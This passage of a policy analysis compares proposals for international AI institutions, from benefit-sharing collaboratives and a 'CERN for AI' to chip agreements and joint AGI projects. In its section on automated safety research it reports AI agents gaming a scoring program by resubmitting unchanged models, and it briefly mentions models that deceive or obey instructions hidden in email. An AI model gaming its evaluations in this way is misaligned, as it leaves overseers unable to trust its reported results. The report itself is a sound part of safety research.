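However, a state will value revocable access less if it thinks the supplier might withdraw it for an unrelated reason. A 40 percent chance of withdrawal reduces the expected value of an offer worth 5 to 3, so the state again does better by refusing. A collaborative would be more convincing than a single government if its rules allowed it to suspend a member only for a proven breach and no supplier could cut off a member alone.

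### Vaccines, reactor fuel and the nuclear bargain

Gavi, the vaccine partnership that Ho and colleagues take as a model, has helped poor countries vaccinate more than a billion children since 2000. Through Gavi, donors promised $1.5 billion in 2009 to raise the price manufacturers received for the first doses of a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. Manufacturers that took the money agreed to sell later doses for no more than $3.50 each. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the vaccine had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. A similar promise could persuade developers to build AI for neglected languages.

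Gavi provides little evidence that offering access can persuade governments to accept restraints they don't want, because the recipient governments wanted children vaccinated as much as the donors did. It does show that conditional rewards need independent checks. Gavi once paid countries $20 for each additional child they vaccinated. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared the official figures with household surveys. Countries had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys supported only 7.4 million.

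The nuclear fuel bank is closer to a bargain over restraint. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply for political reasons. Warren Buffett offered the first $50 million in 2006, governments added about $100 million, and the fuel arrived in 2019. Enrichment plants can also make material for bombs, and the bank's supporters hoped that a guaranteed supply would make countries less interested in enriching uranium themselves. A buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and pay the market price, but it doesn't have to give up enrichment, a condition many developing countries would have opposed.

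There is little sign that the bank has changed any country's plans. Ordinary suppliers already sold reactor fuel reliably, so in terms of the example, *O* was almost as large as *A*. Iran, the country that worried the bank's supporters most, kept enriching uranium. The United Arab Emirates did renounce enrichment, but it did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States in return for civilian nuclear cooperation.

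The largest precedent is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's promise to share civilian nuclear technology with its members. How much this promise achieved is hard to tell, because most members did not want a bomb. The supplier countries also did not reserve the benefit for members. India never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main supplier countries still exempted India from their rules in 2008 and opened civilian nuclear trade to it.

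Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help made proliferation more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received it were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced a military threat. In 2017 Nicholas Miller argued that countries with nuclear power have rarely gone on to build weapons, partly because those that depend on foreign fuel and reactors have more to lose from sanctions. In 1976, for example, South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its reactor financing and hinted that their alliance was at risk. The United States had leverage because it could withdraw South Korea's access to nuclear technology, though the alliance probably mattered more.

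### Useful and dangerous at once

India's reactor is a worrying precedent for sharing general-purpose AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that a collaborative's models could find and fix security flaws in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation campaigns, or give experts a head start in studying threats that other systems will soon pose. But a model that can find flaws in a power grid's software can also help an attacker find them, so more useful access may be more dangerous to share.

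Ho and colleagues propose tight security around the models. They would also either make membership depend on accepting a safety regime or exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Excluding those states would give up any influence over them, so making access conditional on the rules is better, as long as someone can check that members follow them.

A restricted online service is the safest form of access, since the supplier can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a member that breaks the rules. It is also the least attractive to many governments, which do not want their hospitals and ministries to depend on a service that can be switched off from another country. They would prefer models they can run on their own computers, but a collaborative cannot take those back once it has shared them. The restrictions that make an offer safe and enforceable therefore lower *A*, while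 open models raise *O*.

The speed of AI development helps the collaborative a little. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so early access to closed models gives a state roughly that much of a lead on those tasks. But access has to be renewed with each generation of models, and an expelled state would soon be using older technology than the members. This gives the collaborative some leverage over states that want to stay up to date, though much less over those content with last year's model.

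### Building frontier AI together

A collaborative could also develop frontier AI itself, with its members as joint owners. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, draws lessons from Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

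The United States had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone in the 1960s. It shared one because it wanted to gain influence in developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and because it needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the profits, free access to technical information, and contracts in proportion to their investment if their companies' bids were competitive.

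Under Intelsat's temporary agreements, votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1 percent at the start and never less than 50.5 percent. Fourteen important decisions required another 12.5 percent, so the Americans needed some European support. This is what conjecture V2 predicts when one member contributes most. The Europeans had considered a rival system but realized they could not build one. They accepted American control partly because the agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones of 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, eight years after President Kennedy first committed the United States to such a system.

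Intelsat solved a distribution problem, namely how to divide the ownership, profits and control of something that all its members wanted. Its main restraint on them was a ban on separate regional systems, but the 1973 agreements allowed such systems under certain conditions. Competitors multiplied in the following decades, and members privatized Intelsat in 2001. Members' commitment weakened as their outside options improved, as one would expect from such a bargain.

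Forethought recognizes that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did. Militaries built their own satellite systems and left the commercial one to Intelsat, but military and commercial uses are harder to separate in a general-purpose AI model. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands make chips and chipmaking machines that nobody can currently replace. This gives some allies a better bargaining position than Europe had in 1964. The proposal does not settle how to enforce members' commitments if one of them gains a decisive advantage.

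A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes the most explicit exchange of access for restraint. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

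Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the project's equity. Countries that refused could not take part in AI-related trade. The project would reserve ten percent of its equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, Kenya would get about 0.06 percent, or $6 billion if the project were worth $10 trillion.

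This offer would be generous to Kenya, which would give up little because it has no frontier developers. For the same reason, Kenya's promise would do little to make the world safer. China would have to give up a great deal. Forethought would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept that. China would therefore be asked to stop its own frontier training in return for a minor share in an American-led project that planned to build superintelligence. If the Chinese government feared an American lead, it would probably find racing more attractive after such an offer. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

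The founders would also have trouble enforcing the agreement among themselves, because half the data centres would be on American soil and the United States might seize control once it had AGI. Forethought suggests that the leaders of every founding country should have switches to shut the data centres down, and that the model's files should be encrypted so that two thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. It presents these details as a first guess. These safeguards would have to work against the most powerful member when it had the most to gain by breaking its promise.

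### What states can get in 2026

The closest counterpart to Gavi is the proposed Global Fund for AI, which Guterres recommended in 2025. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Contributions would be voluntary. The fund's purpose is development, and Guterres did not make help conditional on recipients accepting rules for frontier AI.

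China has gone further in creating an organization. Its foreign minister and representatives of 28 other states signed the agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Several more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organization had 38 founding members by November, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

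WAICO's aims include wider access to AI, training, common standards and an open-source ecosystem, as well as safe and trustworthy AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who examined the agreement article by article, finds that membership is open to all states, with no requirements for joining. The organization can accept money from companies and individuals as well as governments, if its council approves. Only three states need to ratify the agreement for it to take effect. With three members, two would be enough for a quorum and could make decisions for the whole organization.

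The benefits are modest so far. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. If they all went to WAICO's 37 founding members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Veronika Blablová suggests that WAICO mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She thinks it attracts members because it may offer them AI capabilities, and that China may look like a more predictable partner than the United States. Her evidence includes brief US export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. If she is right, American offers are losing value because buyers fear that the United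 States will withdraw them.

The American approach is to sell AI abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 industry groups to market complete AI systems to other countries under its American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). The government helps these groups find customers but doesn't guarantee them contracts, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). It also gives them priority when it reviews their exports, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). A separate State Department programme aims to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

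The 2025 executive order behind the export programme requires each package to include cybersecurity measures and comply with American export controls. These conditions govern what American companies sell and to whom, but they do not require the buyer's government to test, license or limit advanced AI. The Commerce official David Fogel called the programme part of "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). A buyer has no reason to make a concession for something it could already get, and Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

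In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which AsiaOne described in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Such controls could make Chinese technology easier to withhold, which a conditional offer would require, but the draft leaves open the two routes that most foreign users take, online services and published models.

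| Offer | What a recipient gets | Must its government accept safety rules for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund | Skills, data and computing power | No |
| WAICO | Training, projects and shared technology | No entry requirement, though safe AI is among its aims |
| American export programme | Complete AI systems at a price | No, the conditions concern security and export controls |
| China's draft export controls | No new benefit, but a possible need for a licence | No, they restrict exporters |
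| Forethought's 2026 proposal | Restricted access, trade and equity | Yes, it must stop frontier training |

The existing offers may therefore spread AI's benefits, but they do not secure restraint in return, partly because the suppliers compete. In the earlier example, if two suppliers both insist on the safety rules, a state gains 1 by accepting either offer. If one supplier drops that condition, the state gains 5 because it gets the same access without obligations. That supplier wins a customer and perhaps a diplomatic ally, so each is tempted to drop the condition first.

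Rival suppliers have overcome this temptation before. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries began to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. The two superpowers were still competing for influence around the world, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China may share a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, even if neither will slow its own development. But reactors are physical goods, and the nuclear suppliers needed the cooperation of only a few governments and the companies they licensed. An agreement on AI exports would also have to cover models that developers publish for anyone to download.

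## What problem would a joint safety research project solve?

A benefit-sharing collaborative has leverage only if it can withhold AI from states that reject its rules. A joint safety research project, by contrast, would normally want to give its results away, because a safety method protects more people when more developers use it. But governments can then benefit from the results without contributing to the project.

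### Who would pay for the research?

Suppose each of five states can spend 10 on research that is worth 4 to every state, including itself. Each contribution creates total benefits of 20, but the state that contributes gets back only 4. It loses 6 by contributing, whatever the others do, so none contributes.

| States that pay | Net gain for each state that pays | Net gain for each state that does not | Total net gain |
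|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

A joint project can help by waiting to collect money until enough states have signed up. Three are enough, because each then gains 2. All three have reason to stay if the project would close when any of them left. A fourth member has less reason to stay, since it gains 6 by paying but 12 if it leaves and the other three carry on. The project could therefore end up with three members and two free riders, which is better than no project but well short of the best result. To keep all five states, the project would have to offer members something worth more than 6 that outsiders could not get.

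Now suppose that a research project costs 10 and one state's own benefit from it would be 12. That state would fund the
project for a net gain of 2, and the others would benefit without paying, so no institution is needed. But the same state would not fund by itself a second project that cost 10 and was worth 6 to it and 4 to each of the others, even though the total benefit would be 22.

AI safety includes both kinds of research. No comparable public totals exist for what leading companies spend on it, but they clearly pay for some of it themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) notes that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.8 through extensive alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. A model that lies to customers, or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, is hard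 to sell. Some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make models more useful (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

Companies have less reason to pay for work that mainly helps others. According to a Chatham House essay, supporters of a "CERN for AI" expect private companies to undersupply shared tests of reliability, auditing tools and data for detecting harmful biases. Perhaps the clearest case is a way for a foreign government to check how much computing power a training run used. It might make a treaty possible, but no customer would pay extra for it.

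A joint project should begin with research that no company or government would fund alone. If it worked mainly on problems that companies already have to solve to sell their products, public money would partly replace private money and the world would get little extra safety.

### Getting the results used

Paying for research solves only the first half of the problem. Suppose a safeguard would cause a developer a loss of 5 through delay and reduced performance, but would bring a benefit of 2 to the developer and 20 to everyone else. The developer will not adopt it, even if a joint laboratory publishes the method for free. If more research reduces the loss to 1, the developer will adopt the safeguard without being told to.

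Research can therefore increase the use of safeguards by making them easier to adopt, and there is some evidence that it does. Chen and colleagues report methods that took about half an hour of training on a single chip and largely preserved the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. But if careful testing takes three months and a rival will release its model next week, a developer with a better training method still has a reason to skip the tests. Removing that reason requires a rule that also binds the rival.

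### What carries over from CERN?

CERN is the usual model for the project. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. New members need the unanimous consent of existing members. Each member has one vote, and contributions depend on national income.

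CERN's 25 member states owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, according to CERN. Germany pays 20.4 percent, Britain 15.1 percent, France 13 percent and Estonia less than 0.2 percent. The three largest contributors provide nearly half the money but have only three of the 25 votes. Conjecture V2 predicts that they would demand more control. They may accept equal votes because the choice of which particles to look for has little strategic importance. The United States would be unlikely to accept the same terms for a laboratory that studied American companies' best models.

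The rules also deal with free riding. A state that joins late makes a special payment towards facilities the others have already built, which reduces what the others owe. A member that falls more than two years behind with its payments normally loses its vote. Members pay only for the research programmes they join, but they must join at least one of the basic ones. An AI project could copy all of these rules.

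A joint safety project could copy only part of CERN's openness. CERN's authors must make their peer-reviewed research articles free to read, but the main experiments at its largest accelerator start to release their scientific data about five years after collecting them. The delay gives the physicists who run the experiments first use of the data, and it does no harm because particles behave the same way five years later, but a safety finding about an AI model might be useless by then. Ho and colleagues suggest instead that the project publish whatever matters for safety, while its members jointly own other inventions with commercial value or license them cheaply. Such members-only benefits could keep the fourth and fifth states from leaving.

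CERN also shows that rivals can support the same laboratory, since India and Pakistan both contribute as associate members. But CERN's Convention allows any member state to withhold information for security reasons. AI researchers would constantly run into this exception, which rarely affects particle physicists.

The main reason for having CERN applies least well to AI safety research. Physicists need a few enormous machines that no European country would build alone, and CERN owns them. AI researchers can buy computing power in small units, so a joint safety laboratory could start faster than CERN did, as Chatham House observes. But companies own the most capable models, which the laboratory would most need to study.

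Large scientific projects also tend to move slowly. CERN's members hope to decide on a new accelerator by 2028, and in May 2026 they asked its management to prepare that decision, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). ITER, the fusion experiment that is the other common model for a joint project, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025.

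### Access to models and the loss of researchers

Ho and colleagues saw two difficulties. First, companies may refuse to let the project study their models, because a visiting researcher with enough access could copy a model's files, train an imitation on its answers or work out how the company built it. Any of these could ruin the company's business and spread dangerous technology.

The project could restrict its membership, divide sensitive information among separate teams, and give each team only the access it needs. Researchers can design tests and try to break a model's safeguards through an online service, without seeing the model's files. Those who study models' inner workings need the files, but they can often use an older, less sensitive model.

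These measures make cooperation less risky for a company but give it little reason to cooperate. Chatham House notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but doubts that such promises will mean much without regulation to back them. A government could make access a condition of selling AI in its market, but the laboratory would then depend on the kind of rules that some people hope it will make unnecessary.

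Restricting membership could also limit how many developers around the world recognize and use the research, which is why Ho and colleagues want membership to become broad eventually. But each new member makes the companies' secrets a little less safe, so the project may have to choose between studying the best models and being trusted by the most countries.

The other difficulty is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. Researchers inside a company understand its systems better than outsiders do and can object before a release, so the company may make worse decisions if they leave. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments or advisory roles, which would let people work for the project without leaving their employers. However, researchers still paid by a company may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

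### When AI agents do the research

Both difficulties may change if AI can do part of the research. Chen and colleagues tested whether it can in August 2026, using teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to correct one fault in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any result, and trained the model. A separate program scored the outcome on three to five public tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions, and could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

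For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model on another test that the agents did not know about. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for larger models also worked on those models, which were up to 4.7 times the size.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But human guidance did not seem to help the agents, since thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

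The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, so running a team of five for 48 hours would cost about $960. At $150 an hour, a researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea would cost $1,200.

In the example of the five states, no institution is needed if research worth 4 to each state costs 3 instead of 10, because every state then gains by paying for it alone. Automated research may lower costs this way for faults that people already know how to measure, and Chen and colleagues have published their code for anyone to use. A joint project that planned to hire hundreds of people to work on such faults would be solving a cooperation problem that is disappearing.

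Other faults are harder because they are so new or rare that no test exists for them. Some may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment needs many long, expensive runs. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but they warn that an AI that pursues high scores more strongly might manipulate the tests. People still have to notice new dangers, design tests and judge research that no test can score.

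Access to models becomes more important as this kind of labour gets cheaper. In a final experiment, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. An outside laboratory could have rented the agent but could not have run the experiment, because only Anthropic could provide the unfinished model.

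The shortage is therefore shifting from researchers to computing power and model access, but only for research with clear measures of success. As a result, diverting researchers is less worrying than it was in 2023. An agreement to study models before their release may now be more useful to the project's founders than recruiting famous researchers.

### What could rivals safely share?

Companies worry about losing secrets to competitors, and governments worry about losing them to rival states. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in shared safety research. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technologies, such as how a power grid is defended, or give a partner the chance to sabotage a system. They assessed four areas of research for these risks.

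| Area | Main risks of sharing | Work with less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors may learn about chips or security, and a partner could hide a flaw that lets it cheat | Checking facts such as the computing power used in training, with methods that anyone can examine |
| Protocols and best practice | States may push for standards that suit them | Writing down what all sides already know, such as how to report incidents |
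| Shared infrastructure | A partner could misuse the computing power or tamper with the system | Basic software for running tests |
| Evaluations of models | Techniques that bring out a model's full abilities could help a rival, and tests of cyberattacks may reveal secrets | Tests for bias or false statements |

They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than in the other two areas, though they don't rule those out. Rivals would therefore find it harder to share the project that Ho and colleagues describe, because its computing facility and its tests of advanced models fall in the two harder areas. Allies could run such a laboratory together, but if it included both the United States and China, its members would probably keep their best models out of it.

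A narrower programme on verification would suit rivals better. Companies have little reason to pay for this research, so too little of it gets done. Both sides need to trust the resulting method, and each will trust it more if its own scientists helped to design it. Similarly, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions during the Cold War. To guard against hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find faults.

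Governments and companies can share some safety research without a joint body. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, so the United States benefited from sharing the designs. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A government or company that found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves might have the same reason to share it.

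Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most such papers have no foreign author. A joint programme could build on these contacts and would mainly need to add money and permission to work on sensitive subjects.

### Safety or capability?

The phrase "CERN for AI" now covers plans with quite different purposes. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, included the idea in her political guidelines of July 2024, according to *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The Centre then published a detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, which would cost €30–35 billion over three years, roughly eight times as much per year as CERN's members pay now. The founders would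 be European Union and European Economic Area countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

The plan includes research into making AI reliable and understandable, but it also calls for an institution that can eventually build some of the world's most advanced systems and that makes Europe more competitive from the first day. Centre for Future Generations has suggested elsewhere that Europe could gain a market share worth several trillion euros. A laboratory meant to make Europe more competitive has good reason to keep its most valuable discoveries to itself, including any safety methods that also improve performance.

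Two other plans call for joint development of AI capabilities to make them safer. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage favours pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort to develop AI. He was also an author of the 2023 proposal, so he has described very different versions of a "CERN for AI". The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a plan to move the training of frontier models into a single facility, while an agency monitors everyone else and restricts their access to chips.

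| Plan | Would it build frontier AI? | Issue it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project | No | Under-supplied safety research |
| Centre for Future Generations' European laboratory | Eventually | Europe's dependence on foreign AI |
| Brundage's joint civilian effort | Yes | Competition over frontier capability |
| Single facility described by the Future of Life Institute | Yes, and it would be the only place to do so | Competition over frontier capability |

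Only the AI Safety Project mainly addresses the under-supply of research. The European plan is closer to joint development for the sake of access, and it could add another competitor to the race. The two plans for a common effort would reduce competition only if the leading developers joined, so they still face the enforcement problem. A government asked to support a "CERN for AI" should first ask whether the laboratory would train frontier models, and then whether anyone else would have to stop training them.

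### Would it distract from enforceable rules?

Critics of such laboratories argue that the world lacks enforcement, which more research will not provide. A laboratory is popular because it brings jobs, prestige and discoveries and doesn't require any company to stop doing anything. A government could pay its share, announce that it had acted on AI safety, and then put off regulation for years. Chatham House raises a related concern that focusing on technical fixes to models could distract from regulation, accountability and public engagement.

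It replies that a laboratory would complement national laws and international standards rather than replace them. This is persuasive where rules depend on research that nobody has done. For example, a way to verify a limit on training without exposing secrets could make a treaty acceptable. The reply is much weaker for research on faults that companies are already fixing, because no law depends on the results.

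Negotiations over where to build a large laboratory and who should lead it could use up the ministerial attention and political goodwill needed to agree on rules, both of which are scarcer than money. Money is unlikely to be the main conflict, since rules cost governments little compared with the laboratory. A small verification programme spread across existing universities would avoid most of the negotiations over location and leadership, and governments could start it while they were still arguing about the rules.

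## Which combinations of institutions do designers recommend?

Most proposals combine several institutions because few designers expect one to deal with every AI issue. For example, a good verification method could make a limit on training acceptable, but governments would still have to negotiate the limit and respond when someone exceeded it. The proposals differ over which tasks should share an organization, which countries should belong, and what governments should do first.

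### The main packages

Ho and colleagues call the scientific commission and the joint safety research project an obvious pairing. A commission could pay for research where the evidence is thin, or a research project could gradually take on reporting what experts agree on. They also expect a benefit-sharing collaborative to do safety research, and think it could become a leading safety project with more money. States might accept the standards and monitoring organization's rules in return for computing power or AI technology, possibly from the collaborative. Ho and colleagues devote only a few sentences to these links and do not consider whether any of them could do harm.

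Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, expect a much looser "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through a UN treaty, the IPCC, development banks and coalitions of cities. Klein and Patrick think the form suits AI because governments can work on several issues at once, choose different members for each, and start with non-binding agreements when a treaty isn't feasible. They would create some new bodies but more often extend existing ones. For instance, the World Health Organization could set standards for AI in medicine, and the International Telecommunication Union could keep a record of national AI rules, much as the WTO does for subsidies.

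The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts, recommended a modest set of new institutions in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024): a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. The experts did not recommend an agency with inspectors, though they thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025, and the UN convened its 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for the dialogue's first session, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

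Huw Roberts and his co-authors, writing in *International Affairs* in 2024, argued that governments should give existing international bodies more capacity and coordinate them better. They considered a powerful new AI body unrealistic because of rivalry between states and the poor condition of many international organizations. Their approach avoids the need to found an organization, but it doesn't give existing bodies new powers. For example, a larger budget would not make the International Organization for Standardization's standards binding on governments.

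### Belfield's four connected institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more tightly connected package, with four parts:

1. Each government regulates the largest training runs, at first those above 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would assess the risks before training, and regulators could eventually inspect data centres and refuse permission to release a model.
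2. An International AI Agency harmonizes these national rules, monitors compliance and helps to share the benefits of AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members sell the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency finds compliant.
4. The United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

Access to chips is the main incentive in all four parts. Belfield points out that each of the goods under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Countries also gain little by stockpiling chips, because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. The package depends on progress at the frontier continuing to require ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that there would be much less reason to adopt the package if developers found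 a way around that requirement.

Belfield compares the allied partnership with a purely private project and one run by the US government alone. He ranks the partnership first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. He does not score a joint project with China, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, and he thinks the agency would probably exclude China too. The allies would then own the leading frontier project, write the rules for everyone else and control the supply of chips. Outsiders could reasonably doubt that inspectors would treat the allies' project as strictly as a rival's.

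*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of what chips can currently prove about their use, finds that Belfield's package, the 2023 proposal and several others depend on mechanisms that are not ready. These include meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. The gap is a serious problem for the later stages of Belfield's plan but not for the earlier ones. He suggests that a register of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies, which requires no new hardware. The lack of ready mechanisms matters little for a scientific commission or a development fund.

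### Newer proposals

Taylor Dalton's *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) also starts from rational design theory. Dalton compares AI with earlier technologies to identify the kinds of cooperation problem it may cause, and asks which ones international institutions could or should solve. Dalton concludes that governments should create targeted regimes for discrete problems. The main example is armed conflict, especially autonomous weapons. Governments have less to bargain over when the subject is narrow, so they may agree sooner.

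Separate regimes give up some issue linkage. If governments negotiate access to AI in one place and safety rules in another, a country that loses from the rules cannot easily demand access as compensation. Separate regimes are therefore most suitable where each agreement on its own leaves its members better off. Governments can still link two regimes by requiring membership of one to receive the benefits of the other, as in Belfield's chip agreement.

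*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), by contrast, would put several tasks in one multilateral body. Its members would negotiate safety standards, chips would check compliance locally without revealing private data, and inspectors would conduct an audit if anyone contested the result. The proposal still has to specify what the chips would attest, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how the response would escalate after a breach. Rivals are most likely to disagree on these questions because the answers determine how much each has to reveal and who can punish whom.

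*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest proposal. It combines legal prohibitions with many forms of verification to stop research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. These prohibitions could conflict with a joint safety research project, because some safety research also improves capabilities, and somebody would have to decide whether each study was legal.

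*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes changes to meetings rather than permanent bodies. It would split the international AI summits into a track with limited membership and a broader track on AI in the public interest. Governments would periodically review the entry criteria for the limited track. This would let a small group work faster without excluding everyone else from the summits. But countries in the broader track may find the small group has already settled the questions that matter most to them.

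### Which tasks belong together?

Access and monitoring work only in combination. In the earlier example of a state deciding whether to accept safety rules, inspections without the reward of access would not persuade it to join, and access without inspections would let it join and ignore the rules. With both, if inspectors took a year to discover cheating, the state would keep the rules only if its yearly discount factor was at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If they took three months, the threshold would fall to (10/11)⁴, or about 0.68. Faster detection can therefore make the same reward enough for a much less patient state.

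Monitoring also makes the supplier's promise more credible. If independent inspectors have certified a country, the supplier cannot easily cut it off over an unrelated quarrel and pretend that it broke the rules.

The inspector and the supplier should still be separate organizations. An organization that wants to spread AI as widely as possible has a reason to overlook its members' faults. The US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Belfield would give his agency both tasks, as the IAEA does. Combining them is less worrying if the agency mainly offers training and advice than if it also owns the models.

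Chips and models are to some extent substitutes as rewards, since a country that can buy enough chips has less need for a collaborative's models. But chips are harder to withdraw than an online model because they keep working after delivery unless they can be controlled remotely. Punishment under a chip agreement is therefore slower, since it consists of denying a country that cheats the next generation of chips.

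An organization that both assesses the science and enforces rules gives states a strong reason to politicize the science. A state that dislikes a finding may lose only some prestige if the report just informs governments, but if the finding automatically closes export markets worth billions, the state will fight over who writes the report and how they define danger. In the beef hormone dispute, for example, the European Union lost at the WTO but kept its ban, accepted retaliatory tariffs and commissioned new studies to defend its position.

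The ozone treaty avoids much of this conflict because expert panels assess the evidence and governments vote separately on the cuts. AI institutions could divide the work the same way. A standards and monitoring organization would need its own technical staff to judge particular models, but they could apply tests that governments had already agreed on, which would leave them less discretion than experts have when writing a general assessment.

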